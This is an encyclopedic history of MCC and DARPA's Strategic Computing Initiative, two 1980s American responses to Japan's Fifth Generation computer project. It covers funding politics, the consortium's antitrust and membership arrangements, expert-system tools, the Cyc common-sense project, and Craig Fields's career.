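# MCC and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative: two American answers to Japan's Fifth Generation project

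## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American alarm

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) and the Strategic Computing Initiative were American research efforts of the 1980s in advanced computing and artificial intelligence (AI). Competing American firms owned and initially funded MCC, which was based in Austin, Texas. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, ran Strategic Computing and spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. Both efforts took shape in the two years after October 1981, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year programme to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the DARPA effort, sums up the Japanese promise as machines capable of human intelligence.

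### What MITI announced

The number five came from a habit of sorting computers by their parts. First-generation machines used vacuum tubes, and second-generation machines used individual transistors. The third generation put several components on one silicon chip, and the fourth, which American firms had reached by the late 1970s, put a whole processor on one. Accounts of the fifth differ. Roland and Shiman describe it as another jump in chip density. Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Thinking' computers* in January 1983 that fifth-generation machines would talk, translate, infer and learn. The Japanese account is closer to his. According to *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, from the Information Processing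 Society of Japan (IPSJ) Computer Museum, the technical goal was "knowledge-based" computing, and MITI chose the name to suggest something pioneering.

MITI gave the work to a new body, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which opened in April 1982. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* explains that the institute's founders chose logical inference as the basic operation of future computers and logic programming as the way to write software for them. Unlike an ordinary program, which lists the steps a computer must take, a logic program lists facts and rules, and the computer looks for a chain of them that answers a question. Given the facts that Hanako is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, plus a rule defining a grandmother, it can work out who Yumi's grandmother is.

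The main language for this was Prolog, which was invented in Europe. American AI researchers mostly used Lisp, a language for handling lists of symbols, and often ran it on special machines. In both Japan and the United States, the kind of AI nearest to commercial use was the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's judgement by applying many hand-written if-then rules. In 1983 DARPA's planners estimated that the most advanced expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second.

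All of this is symbolic computing, which works on words, facts and relations, while scientific computing works mostly on numbers. Symbolic computing needs very fast machines. A conventional computer has one processor that carries out instructions one at a time. Dertouzos said the biggest machines of the day ran 100 million instructions a second, which he thought was far too slow for even the most basic recognition of a visual scene. His solution, like ICOT's, was parallel processing, which splits a computation among many processors that work at the same time.

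There was a catch, which Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, set out in a 1983 planning paper. Numerical work divides neatly, because a programmer can see in advance which calculations can run side by side. Symbolic work is much less regular, and the machine has to divide the job while doing it. So ICOT had chosen the harder kind of computing to run in parallel. (The easier kind was not easy either. The University of Illinois had finished a parallel computer, the ILLIAC IV, in 1972 with DARPA's money, and it was the fastest in the world until its closure in 1981, but it cost an enormous amount and programmers found it very hard to use.)

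Dertouzos told The Christian Science Monitor that the Japanese government would put in $500 million over the decade and that Japanese companies would match it. The billion dollars that Americans heard about was an expectation, not a fixed budget, because ICOT divided the project into three stages, planned each one at the end of the stage before, and made the budget depend on results.

### American AI funding before the announcement

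American AI research had been short of money for a few years. DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) had been the main funder of academic computer science since 1962. It gave most of its money to a few universities, mainly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and asked for little in return. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that his group described its plans to the agency in general terms and then did whatever it thought right with the money.

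Congress turned against this sort of arrangement during the Vietnam War. Senator Mike Mansfield attached a ban on basic research to the Pentagon's 1970 appropriation, and although Congress repealed the ban a year later, the Pentagon largely continued to follow it. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, was especially keen on this approach. He asked six questions about every proposal, including what was new in it, how he would measure success and what the "mid-term exams" would be. By his account, a delegation of AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon" and told him that his job was to get money to good people and not ask questions.

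He cut speech research drastically when it missed its targets, and he favoured work with a visible use, such as Lisp machines and a simulated naval command centre. At the start of the 1970s about 60 per cent of IPTO's money had gone to basic research and 40 per cent to applied. Roland and Shiman find those shares roughly reversed under Heilmeier, and basic research still had only 42 per cent in the budget for fiscal 1980. Since he also held the office's total budget flat, this was a real loss for basic research. (They add that, by all accounts, some of his reforms did the field good.)

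Kahn took over IPTO in 1979 and made a growing budget a condition of accepting the job. By 1982 he had $82 million a year. He already wanted a good deal more, because he thought computers would transform society and believed that chips, parallel machines and AI were all close to major advances. MITI's announcement gave him another reason. A good part of the American reaction likewise came from people who already wanted funding restored.

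### Who raised the alarm

Dertouzos raised the alarm early and loudly. "I got on the horn and started screaming", he said later. He told The Christian Science Monitor he was stunned that MITI's goals matched his own laboratory's almost exactly, and that the Japanese meant to get there first, perhaps by 1990. He wrote to the presidents of American computer companies, went to see the Defense Science Board (a panel that advises the Pentagon) and began working with Kahn and with DARPA's director, Robert Cooper. His letters helped to prompt the meeting of executives that led to MCC.

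His evidence that Japan wanted supremacy in computing, and not just a better industry, came partly from a conversation over lunch. Someone asked the project's leader, Tohru Moto-oka of Tokyo University, whether supremacy was the goal. Moto-oka hesitated but finally said yes, and he gave the same answer two days later before a large audience. His answers may settle what he wanted, but they aren't evidence that Japan could achieve it.

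Dertouzos still had reason to fear for American industry. Japanese firms had already taken the lead in cars and consumer electronics and were gaining fast in memory chips. He wanted tax credits covering 60 or 80 per cent of the cost of research with a horizon of 10 to 15 years, and he wanted competing companies to do research jointly. By late 1983 he was warning in Newsweek of another Pearl Harbor.

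In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck reached a wider public with their book *The Fifth Generation*. Feigenbaum led one of the groups that had pioneered expert systems, had many contacts in Japan, and had long received IPTO funding. He and McCorduck mainly argued that "knowledge engineering", the craft of building programs like expert systems, would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States was in deep trouble unless it organised a systematic effort to compete. The newspaper reviewer Neil Birss described the book as a call to arms in *Computers that think in Japanese?*, and the electronics industrialist Clive Sinclair endorsed the British edition.

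Feigenbaum took the case to Congress at hearings on 29 and 30 June 1983. The U.S. House of Representatives published the record as *Japanese technological advances and possible United States responses using research joint ventures* (1984). Feigenbaum told the members that reasoning machines were inevitable, "the manifest destiny of computing". He named DARPA, which he compared to MITI, as one of the institutions that could respond to Japan.

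Roland and Shiman write that Feigenbaum infected the legislators with his alarm. The dates only partly support this. Congress was already worried when he testified in June, and he gave it a theory of what the threat was. In April, Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, was already complaining to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat, and pointing to what had happened to the car industry.

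The alarm also somewhat confused two kinds of computer. In November 1983 Don Fuqua, chairman of the House Science and Technology Committee, declared that "Japan is threatening our entire computer industry". He was opening hearings on supercomputers, which in practice meant machines for fast arithmetic, while ICOT was trying to build something else. Physics Today noted that American companies had built 85 of the 87 most powerful computers then running outside the communist countries. That lead did not prove that the American industry was safe from ICOT, but it does show how far Japan had to come.

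### The sceptics

Cooper and Kahn went to Japan to see for themselves. They came back thinking the Japanese were far behind the United States in both computing and AI, and on the wrong technical path. Cooper did not regard the project as a major threat. He thought the real motive was translation, because Japan was always at a disadvantage in dealing with Western countries and hoped that powerful machines would help it overcome the language barrier. Jack Schwartz, a New York University mathematician who later ran DARPA's computing office, called it "a foolish project misconceived from the beginning".

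Cooper and Kahn's private doubts are probably sincere, since they had every reason to talk the threat up. It helped them raise money, and Cooper admits he used it for that. But Roland and Shiman interviewed both men in the 1990s, when the outcome of the Japanese project was known, and Schwartz's remark dates from 1987, so hindsight may have altered their memories a little. In September 1982, Kahn was writing that Japan aimed to lead the world in computers by the 1990s and that AI was the last American stronghold.

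John McCarthy (1983), the inventor of Lisp, made the best sceptical case on record from the time in his review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book. He thought building parallel machines for logic programs was straightforward engineering, and he had little doubt that ICOT would manage it. He was less sure about moving the world's computing over to the intelligent processing of knowledge, because some of the goals, including common-sense reasoning, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

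McCarthy had visited ICOT and found about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, on three-year loans from the big Japanese computer firms. He admired the arrangement, but when he asked who was working on common sense in machines, his own field, he learned that no one was. He also did not accept that only one country's computer industry could survive.

He was just as wary of the American response. He argued that an Apollo-style programme works when planners can foresee every step, and that it cuts whatever is not in the plan, which would be disastrous in a field where nobody can tell which research will matter. He preferred that researchers propose their own goals and compete for funds. He acknowledged that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had been properly cautious on this point.

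### What the project delivered

The project ran for eleven years and ended in March 1993. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts its staff at around 100 young engineers and its cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million. That cost is less than half of the billion dollars Dertouzos had expected from government and industry together, and less than the share he expected from government alone.

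For this ICOT got five models of a "parallel inference machine", one with 512 processors and another with 256, along with an operating system and a parallel logic language called KL1. According to ICOT's own summary, a test program that searched for logical proofs ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. Perfect division of the work would have made it 256 times faster, so the machine lost only about a seventh of the possible speed-up, which is a good engineering result for the sort of irregular work that Kahn had described as hard to divide. But because the baseline was one of ICOT's own processors, the figure does not show how the machine compared with an ordinary computer at the same price, which a customer would have wanted to know.

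The project did less well on its larger promises. ICOT produced a legal reasoning system and a program that helped write other programs, but its 1992 list of achievements includes no machine that converses or translates. The list mentions natural language among the fields where ICOT's methods would find further use. ICOT then spent two more years moving KL1 and its main programs onto standard Unix computers, which suggests that its engineers expected to find users there. The two biggest machines went to the National Science Museum in Tokyo.

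Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, describes the technical goal simply as parallel inference, and by that standard the project achieved most of what it set out to do. It came nowhere near giving Japan command of the world's information industry, which was the standard Dertouzos and Feigenbaum had set for it. McCarthy had correctly predicted both outcomes ten years earlier. By the time the results were known, the United States had long since responded with MCC, funded by its member companies, and Strategic Computing, funded by the Pentagon.

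## MCC: a research company owned by competitors

MCC was the idea of William Norris, founder and chairman of Control Data, a Minneapolis computer maker. In early 1982 he gathered industry leaders in Orlando, Florida, and proposed that competing firms pay for research together. He thought they could build a much larger stock of basic knowledge by pooling their money, then compete on the products each made from it. The firms had never worked this way. A mid-1990s Texas Monthly history of MCC describes them as tremendously reluctant to share information, and credits Norris with winning them over by reminding them of the Fifth Generation project.

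The firms recruited Bobby Ray Inman to run the company. He was a retired admiral who had headed the National Security Agency and served as deputy director of the CIA. He had a history degree and a career in naval intelligence, so the firms presumably did not hire him for expertise in chips. He told Bachik (1986), in *Interview with Admiral Bobby Ray Inman*, that the first call came on 4 October 1982, three months after he left the Navy. He accepted on 21 January 1983 and became MCC's first employee.

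Accounts differ on how many companies founded MCC, mostly because more companies kept joining. Time's *A U.S. high-tech combine* counted ten when Inman took the job. *Cooperation is key*, an interview with him from September 1983, gives thirteen. Bivens (1985), a reporter for the Philadelphia Inquirer, gives twelve charter members, including Control Data, Honeywell and Sperry. MCC had 20 shareholders by early 1985 and 21 by that December, so any count of 19 founders must include firms that joined later.

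### Austin's bid

Fifty-seven cities in 27 states offered to host MCC, and Austin won in May 1983. Andrew Young, the mayor of Atlanta, said, "I gather Texas bought it". The University of Texas promised 20 acres on the north side of the city and a building worth more than $20 million, which MCC would rent for $1 a year. Local banks subsidised mortgages for the staff, businesses offered temporary offices, and companies lent their jets for recruiting trips.

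Texas also spent money on the university. The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Roles for Universities in Information Technology R&D* (1985), a study for Congress, lists 30 new faculty posts, 75 graduate fellowships, $5 million for laboratory equipment and at least $1 million a year to support research. This probably mattered as much as the building. MCC expected to hire many of its future researchers from nearby universities, and Inman worried that taking professors away from their students would soon leave nobody to hire.

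The bargain was an odd one for Texas, because most of the member companies were elsewhere and MCC was meant to send its results to them. Two of the Texans who had courted MCC later recalled that its officials had promised only good publicity, which they delivered. Much the same team of Texans went on to win Sematech, a consortium through which companies shared the cost of research to improve chip manufacturing, and several chip makers and their suppliers followed it to Texas.

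### Antitrust law and the companies that stayed out

Competitors who did research together took a legal risk. Under American antitrust law, anyone who proved that a conspiracy among rivals had injured their business could collect three times their losses, and nobody could be sure how a court would treat a laboratory owned by a dozen rivals. Observers told Bivens that the risk may have frightened off Westinghouse, Burroughs and Xerox. Inman testified about the issue before a House subcommittee in September 1983 and used his Washington contacts to help get the law changed.

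The *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* became law that October. It barred courts from treating a joint research venture as automatically illegal and required them to judge whether it was reasonable, taking into account its effects on competition. The Act also cut the damages a venture could face from three times the loss to the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. To qualify for this limit, a venture had to tell the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission who its members were and what it planned to do. The limit covered only conduct within that description, and the venture had to report any change of membership within 90 days to keep it.

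So the Act did not exempt joint research from antitrust law, and an injured competitor could still sue and win. The Act's definition of joint research also excluded most of the conduct that worries antitrust lawyers, such as members exchanging prices and sales figures that the research did not require, or agreeing on what each would produce.

According to Gibson, Smilor and Avery's *R&D consortia and technology transfer* (1989), MCC was the first consortium to register under the Act. Inman had already been at work for 21 months when the Act passed, so Texas Monthly is wrong that Congress had to rewrite the law to accommodate MCC's birth. The Act may have done more for MCC's imitators than for MCC. The IC2 Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial* counts more than 200 consortia formed in the United States after MCC, which it calls the country's first for-profit consortium.

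The two largest absentees were IBM and AT&T. Bivens attributes this to their own research, which was strong enough that they had little to learn from other companies. That makes sense given how MCC worked. A company with a great laboratory of its own would have been paying to help weaker rivals catch up. MCC was really for everyone else, the middle-sized firms that could not keep up broad, long-range research on their own. (Bell Communications Research did join in 1985. It was the research arm of the regional telephone companies that came out of AT&T's break-up.)

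### How membership worked

To join MCC, a company first bought a share, which gave it a seat on the board. The first members paid $150,000, and by early 1985 some had paid as much as $500,000. In December 1985, the trade magazine Electronics (1985) reported that the price had reached $1 million. MCC later cut it to $250,000. Texas Monthly gives the original price as $500,000, but the two reports from 1985 agree on $150,000 and were written much closer to the events.

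Companies paid for research separately from the share. Each chose programmes from MCC's list and committed up to $1 million a year to them for three to ten years. A company that joined a programme late paid a 25 per cent surcharge on what the programme had already cost. Only a programme's sponsors received its results, and MCC put card locks on its elevators to keep people off the wrong floors.

Sponsors then had exclusive rights to the programme's results for three years, after which MCC could license them to anyone. MCC made no products itself. Inman said that its job was to develop the technology and that commercial use was up to the companies. Firms that did not want to buy a share could become associates for $25,000 a year, but they got only briefings on general progress.

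These rules gave sponsors a lead over outsiders but not over one another. Eleven companies sponsored the chip packaging work, for example, and all of them got the same results. A sponsor could get ahead of the others only by turning results into products faster.

Bivens reports that MCC budgeted $30 million for research in 1984 and planned on $65 million for 1986, while the Office of Technology Assessment gives $50 million to $60 million a year. Some accounts give nearly $70 million for 1985. That looks only slightly high for the date, since Texas Monthly puts MCC's peak revenue at $70 million a year. The staff grew just as quickly, from 188 researchers in February 1985 to about 450 employees working in research by September 1986.

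### What the programmes produced

MCC began with four programmes. It planned six years for chip packaging, seven or eight for software, eight for computer-aided design and ten for advanced computer architecture. The architecture programme covered databases, parallel processing, ways to make computers easier to use, and AI. The AI work included Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge for computers to use.

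Advanced computer architecture was the programme closest to ICOT's work, and it had the fewest sponsors. *Electronics* counted eight in December 1985, compared with ten for software, eleven for packaging and twelve for computer-aided design. Norris had brought the companies together by talking about the Japanese project, but most of them put their money into more ordinary problems.

MCC's most successful work was in packaging, the case that protects a chip and the connections that carry electricity to and from it. In 1985 silicon took up 5 to 10 per cent of a circuit board's area. MCC wanted to raise this to between 25 and 50 per cent, which would make machines smaller and faster without any change to the chips. Barry Whalen, who led the work, had spent 20 years at TRW, an aerospace and electronics company, and so knew industry better than many of his colleagues at MCC. His group improved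 modules that hold several chips, designed a more compact board to mount them on, and helped to develop tape-automated bonding, in which a machine attaches chips to a reel of flexible plastic that looks like camera film.

3M, the materials company, sold the tape for this process. When MCC made its first big transfer of the technology, 3M was having trouble with its own assembly line in Austin. It sent technicians to MCC's workshops and had the line adjusted in 60 days. In a Wall Street Journal article, a 3M employee says this would have taken more than a year without MCC. That is one member's estimate, but 3M did use shared research to fix a problem of its own, as Norris had promised. In the same article, MCC concedes that Japanese firms were ahead in applying the process to consumer products such as pocket televisions.

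MCC's computer-aided design program had the most sponsors and ended worst. Engineers had once mapped circuits with coloured pencils on butcher paper, which was impractical for a chip with a million transistors. MCC set out to build software that would let engineers design a chip with 200,000 transistors in as little as a month. By December 1985 it had one part working, a chip-layout program with 80,000 lines of code in the C programming language. Several sponsors were interested in putting it into commercial products.

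MCC, however, planned to convert the program to Lisp and make it part of a much larger package, with up to a million lines of Lisp code. A single Lisp statement could replace several in another language, so researchers could build prototypes quickly, and when MCC started, many people thought Lisp was the language of the future. About 70 per cent of MCC's design programs used it between 1985 and 1988.

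But none of the member companies adopted Lisp. By the time MCC's researchers tried to rescue the project, a new industry was selling design software that made theirs redundant. MCC's spokesman, Bill Stotesbery, called computer-aided design "the closest thing we had to a failure". In hindsight, the sponsors' interest in the C version looks like a warning that MCC missed.

The software programme started late, in September 1984, and aimed to make programmers between 10 and 100 times more productive. Within months its managers had narrowed the work to the early stages of a large project, when a team decides what a program has to do and how to divide it up. MCC's chief scientist, John Pinkston, estimated that these stages took 50 to 60 per cent of the effort of designing software. The Los Angeles Times' *Goals, Current Status of MCC's Programs* reported in November 1986 that the ten sponsors had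 yet to receive any technology from the programme.

### Why the results did not reach the members

MCC's founders expected their hardest problem to be technology transfer, which means getting companies to use research results. They planned to have member companies lend researchers to MCC for several years, after which the researchers would take what they had learned back to their employers. Only about a quarter of the professional staff were to come from outside the member companies.

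The trouble was that a company has little reason to send its best people to a laboratory that it shares with its rivals. Inman said that members offered him the researchers they could spare, and that some had "undoubtedly" given their best ones financial incentives to stay. He turned down many of the candidates and hired elsewhere. In early 1985 about 60 per cent of the researchers were outsiders, as were six of the seven project directors. (Inman later told Texas Monthly that he went outside for 90 per cent of the researchers. The Office of Technology Assessment and Bivens, who were both writing at the time, agree on roughly 60, so either the share rose a good deal afterwards or he was exaggerating.)

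Inman probably got better researchers this way, but MCC lost the people who would have taken its results back to the member companies. Some of the new staff came from universities and did not know the industry. The companies got written reports instead of returning employees, and Inman soon found that people there were not reading them. Those who did were often too junior to act on them. David Gibson, who co-wrote a book about MCC, describes a reader in Dallas who wanted to talk to the researchers but could not get the money for a two-day trip to Austin.

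Visits did not always help either. Laszlo Belady, who oversaw the software division, said that companies should have sent development engineers but often sent researchers, who saw MCC as competition for their own budgets. Jerry Werner, who was responsible for technology transfer in computer-aided design, added that members did not like to describe their problems in detail because they feared other members would learn of them. MCC's staff therefore had to work out what would be useful to members without a full account of their problems.

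Leonard Weisberg, a vice president of Honeywell, was the harshest critic. He said his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and "didn't get anything for it". At meetings he would ask what MCC expected to accomplish, and no one had an answer.

Some of this criticism is unfair. As of 1985, Honeywell was funding computer architecture and computer-aided design but not packaging, which produced most of the usable results. Computer architecture was a ten-year programme unsuited to sponsors that wanted results within the year, and the head of its database work said openly that his group was avoiding quick results.

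Inman blamed the members. In September 1986 he told the Christian Science Monitor (*Moving US technology out of laboratories to the marketplace*) that MCC could do nothing from within to speed them up. It could put out plenty of water, he said, but "you can't make the horses drink". He thought high American interest rates made companies look for quick returns, whereas Japanese banks financed a product and stayed with it until it was finished.

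The experience of NCR, a maker of computers and business machines, partly supports his view. The company regularly sent scientists to Austin to look for technology it could use, and Texas Monthly counts it as one of the happy exceptions. Even so, Roy Kuntz, a former NCR official, thought MCC's early research had been too general and "almost an unfocused approach". The sponsors also can't be blamed for the choice of Lisp. They wanted MCC's design program, but MCC began rewriting it in Lisp, which they did not use.

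### Shorter projects under Grant Dove

Inman left at the end of 1986 to run a new company that would buy defence-electronics firms. The Los Angeles Times' *MCC High-Tech Consortium Selects New Chief* reported in March 1987 that the board had chosen Grant Dove, an engineer with 28 years at Texas Instruments, to start in July. Allied-Signal, Unisys and Lockheed, three of the 20 members, had already said they would leave at the end of the year, and General Electric was considering it.

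Factors besides the quality of the research contributed to these departures. Lockheed gave financial reasons, and the other companies had come into MCC through mergers. Many of the founding companies had also invested heavily in mainframes, the large central computers that businesses used, and that market was collapsing. Gibson said a company found it easier to cut back on MCC than to lay off someone down the hallway.

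Dove shortened the timetable of many projects and reorganised them around what the members needed. He had little money for new projects, and he spent most of his time persuading members to stay and looking for replacements for those who left. In 1988 MCC began letting companies that owned no share in it join research projects alongside the members. It also became more willing to take government money.

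Dove also let some researchers leave and start companies with technology that the members had paid for but did not want to develop. The first was Katherine Hammer, who had written software at MCC that moved data between different databases. None of the companies sponsoring her work would bring it to market. In 1990 she became president of a firm that sold the software, with sales of $3.5 million in its first full year and twice that in its second. This is good evidence for Inman's side of the argument, because the research was clearly worth something and its sponsors had declined to sell it.

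MCC therefore entered 1988 with 17 of its 20 shareholders from a year earlier, plus any replacements Dove had found. In 1992 the National Academies still described it as almost entirely privately funded, but that funding was shrinking. By about 1994 annual revenue had fallen from a peak of $70 million to about $40 million, and a new member could buy a share for a quarter of the 1985 price.

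## AI aims, people and money that linked the two

MCC and Strategic Computing both funded work on the same weakness in expert systems. An expert system could do well in its own specialty, but its builders had to start almost from nothing for each new specialty. MYCIN, a Stanford program for medical diagnosis, took twenty person-years in the early 1970s and ended up with 475 rules. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000. At MYCIN's pace, one such system would take more than 1,200 person-years, so MCC and DARPA both looked for something that programmers could reuse.

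DARPA and MCC took nearly opposite approaches to expert systems. An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case. DARPA tried to buy a general engine to which anyone could add the knowledge a job required, while MCC tried to write down general knowledge that any program could use. Edward Feigenbaum had argued since the late 1960s that a program's success depends mainly on how much it knows and how good that knowledge is. If he was right, the engine DARPA wanted mattered less than the knowledge MCC was trying to record.

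### DARPA's general-purpose tools

Programmers call an expert system without its knowledge a shell. Stanford researchers had already made one by removing the medical rules from MYCIN. In February 1984 Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, advertised for a much more powerful shell, received fifty proposals and picked six. Five addressed particular problems, such as how a program should reason with uncertain facts. The sixth came from Teknowledge, a young Californian company that proposed to build a complete tool. Lynn Conway, who was helping to run Strategic Computing, insisted on a second tool-builder, so Ohlander added IntelliCorp, another start-up a few miles away.

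Feigenbaum had helped create both companies, so he stood to gain from the national effort he had urged on Congress. Ohlander does not seem to have had stronger proposals to choose from, but these were still unlikely to succeed. Teknowledge had never sold anything like the tool it was promising. IntelliCorp had first sold biologists access to a program that helped them clone genes, then turned to shells when sales were poor.

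Under its first contract, worth $1,286,781, IntelliCorp promised a tool that would help people enter knowledge, compare hypothetical situations, make plans, keep its conclusions consistent and explain how it had reached them. Researchers had worked on all of these abilities, but nobody had combined them in one program. Teknowledge's tool, ABE, was a layer of software that would let programs written in different languages work together. DARPA budgeted $1.8 million for its first two years, and in October 1986 the manager in charge asked for another $5.4 million. IntelliCorp also won a renewal and a separate $2.8 million order that included work on military applications. Leaving out the renewal, whose value is unclear, these sums come to about $11 million. Strategic Computing's military applications included a self-driving land vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. Its planners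 hoped to build all of them on such a tool, but the $11 million was roughly 1 per cent of what the initiative spent.

Neither Teknowledge nor IntelliCorp delivered the system it had planned. Teknowledge's ABE was late and lacked much of what the company had promised. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work, concluded that joining such different parts would for now take "intelligence on the part of developers". IntelliCorp built a demonstration program with a good part of the planned abilities and moved some of them into KEE, the shell it already sold. Then its chief researcher, Richard Fikes, left for Stanford in October 1987. His colleagues kept improving their own pieces, but no one integrated them.

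Lisp also caused trouble for Teknowledge, which had written ABE in it. General Motors, one of the company's main investors, wanted its expert systems in C. Teknowledge could not spend money from its second DARPA contract on translating ABE into C, so it had to pay for the translation another way. The same mismatch hurt MCC's design software.

The companies also lost their patron when Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987. He had just published an essay arguing that expert systems owed their successes to clever, specialised programming rather than any general principle of intelligence. On his first trip to the West Coast, he sat at one end of a hotel dining hall and called in the contractors one by one. Each had to stand at the far end and justify the project in fifteen minutes or less. Fikes called it "Kafkaesque". Schwartz did not cancel the contracts, but he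 refused to extend them or fund them in full, and he wanted the companies to deliver whatever they had by the end of fiscal 1990.

Because of his cuts, the tools never got the full trial DARPA had planned, but he was probably right. ABE was struggling for technical reasons, and both companies survived by building custom systems for one client at a time, as he would have predicted. In a 1987 article, Hayes-Roth still wrote that Strategic Computing aimed for 10,000 rules or more and a hundredfold gain in speed, but when he revised it for 1992, he made no forecast about speed.

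The Navy used ABE, which the money helped fund, for a prototype of a system that let the commander of the Pacific fleet compare campaign plans. Contractors also used ABE to assemble the Pilot's Associate, DARPA's electronic assistant for fighter pilots.

### Cyc and common sense

Doug Lenat, who led MCC's Cyc project, came from the same circle. He had done his doctorate at Stanford, which DARPA funded heavily, and MCC recruited him from there in 1984. His early programs used rules of thumb to look for new ideas, first in mathematics and later in other fields. One of them won competitions with tactics no human had thought of. All of the programs started well but then stopped finding new ideas, and Lenat concluded that they had too little knowledge of the world.

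MCC could give Lenat dozens of researchers, where a university would have given him a few graduate students. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) makes the case for the project by arguing that expert systems are brittle because they have nothing to fall back on when a problem lies outside their rules. A person would use more general knowledge, or an analogy with a quite different subject. The paper quotes John McCarthy on this point and acknowledges Feigenbaum's help.

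Cyc at first stored knowledge in "frames". A frame describes one thing through a list of labelled slots, and the slots have frames of their own. Lenat and colleagues gave the example of grebes, a family of diving birds. The frame for grebes had a slot for their level in the biological classification, filled with "supergenus". That slot's own frame recorded that the slot was a special case of "element of". From these two entries Cyc could infer that grebes are an element of the class of supergenera, which nobody had typed in.

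Common sense works the same way with homelier material. One of the paper's examples is that an object can't be in two places at once. In simplified notation:

*If At(x, p, t), and p and q are separate places, then not At(x, q, t).*

If a program has this rule and is told that a van was in Dallas at noon, it can infer that the van was not in Austin then. An expert system for planning deliveries would miss this unless its builders had thought to include the rule, and they might well not have, because no expert would think it worth mentioning.

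Lenat also hoped that the work would get easier as Cyc grew, because copying and changing a similar entry is quicker than writing a new one, and a large knowledge base has more entries to copy. The paper describes a hypothetical Cyc that has learned an analogy between medicine and warfare, with bacteria as enemy soldiers and drugs as weapons. If it had a rule about sending infiltrators to undermine an enemy, it could propose a medical counterpart and fill in most of the details itself.

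An example in the same paper suggests how hard this would be. The sentence "Grebes have small wings" had six possible meanings. The wings might be small compared with a metre stick, the wings of other water birds, the rest of the grebe, and so on. Each meaning needed its own kind of slot. Lenat told Texas Monthly that his team kept diaries, visited shops, went through the Yellow Pages and interviewed small children to collect "all the grubby little things we know about the world". In the end they relied mostly on introspection.

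The goal for Cyc kept growing, though the published figures do not measure quite the same thing. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. *Cyc*, a progress report from 1990, gave the target as about 100 million axioms, the basic statements from which the system reasons. Lenat (1995) described a plan to write a million axioms by hand, after which Cyc would learn the rest by reading, starting in the mid-1990s. He also wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success". Around 1994 he told Texas Monthly that Cyc would be able to read children's books and encyclopedias in about a year.

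MCC funded Cyc for ten years, until the project moved to a new company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, estimates that it eventually grew to about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years. Liu judges that the project failed, because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came, and also blames Cycorp's secrecy. That secrecy slightly weakens the verdict of "no evidence of general intelligence", since outsiders had little chance to look for any. But language models have since learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without a hand-written foundation, which counts heavily against Lenat's belief that a machine needed one before it could learn by reading.

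Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) take a kinder view in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*. They write that the goal of a comprehensive, many-purpose store of knowledge like Cyc is still alive. On their account, Lenat saw a real need, even if Cyc did not meet it. The 32 signatories include Michael Genesereth, whom Lenat had thanked in 1985, and many of them have spent their careers on this kind of AI. They are hardly neutral, but they are also the people best placed to know what is missing.

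### Craig Fields

Craig Fields connected the two efforts more closely than anyone else. In an oral history interview (DARPA, 2007), he said he joined DARPA in March 1974 because his friend J.C.R. Licklider, who was returning to run IPTO, asked him to. He left the Harvard faculty for what he thought would be a two-year experiment. In 1983 he worked with Robert Kahn and Charles Buffalano on the timeline for Strategic Computing, a chart with arrows running from definition to demonstration that gave Congress the schedule it wanted. He also persuaded Schwartz to run the computing office, which contributed to the end of the Teknowledge and IntelliCorp work.

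Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chose Fields as DARPA's director in May 1989, according to the Associated Press' *Cheney Names Head of Pentagon Research Agency* (1989). Fields thought the United States should copy Japan's industrial policy, and he wrote to the Commerce Department that "we need a national religious conversion". But George Bush's White House thought the government should not choose commercial winners.

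The two sides clashed over a small investment. In April 1990 DARPA put $4 million into Gazelle Microcircuits, a Californian start-up that made gallium arsenide chips and had been talking to Japanese investors. In return DARPA would get a share of profits and royalties. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hi-Tech Short-Circuit* notes that Congress had authorised funds for deals like this, in which the agency could recover its investment. Competitors still complained. The Pentagon told Fields to resign, take another post or be dismissed. Eleven members of Congress from both parties demanded his reinstatement, without success. When DARPA's interviewer raised the subject in 2007, Fields said only that "you should check the public record".

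By July he was president of MCC. Los Angeles Times' *Craig Fields has been promoted to president* (1991) reported that he also became chief executive the following March. He ended some long-standing projects, though not Cyc, and made a policy of spinning off companies, which Grant Dove had allowed only occasionally. He thought members received MCC's technology too early to use it, so he offered them the first chance to pay for further development. If they declined, outsiders could invest and MCC would collect licence fees, an arrangement based on much the same thinking as the Gazelle deal.

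In September 1992 Fields set up a subsidiary, MCC Ventures, that could also back outside companies. The first was RTB Technology, which stacked chips to save space. A rival called Staktek sued, alleging that RTB was using its trade secrets. The jury found MCC liable because of its joint enterprise with RTB, although nobody accused MCC's own staff of taking part. It awarded $26.75 million, about two-thirds of MCC's annual revenue. The parties later settled for an undisclosed amount.

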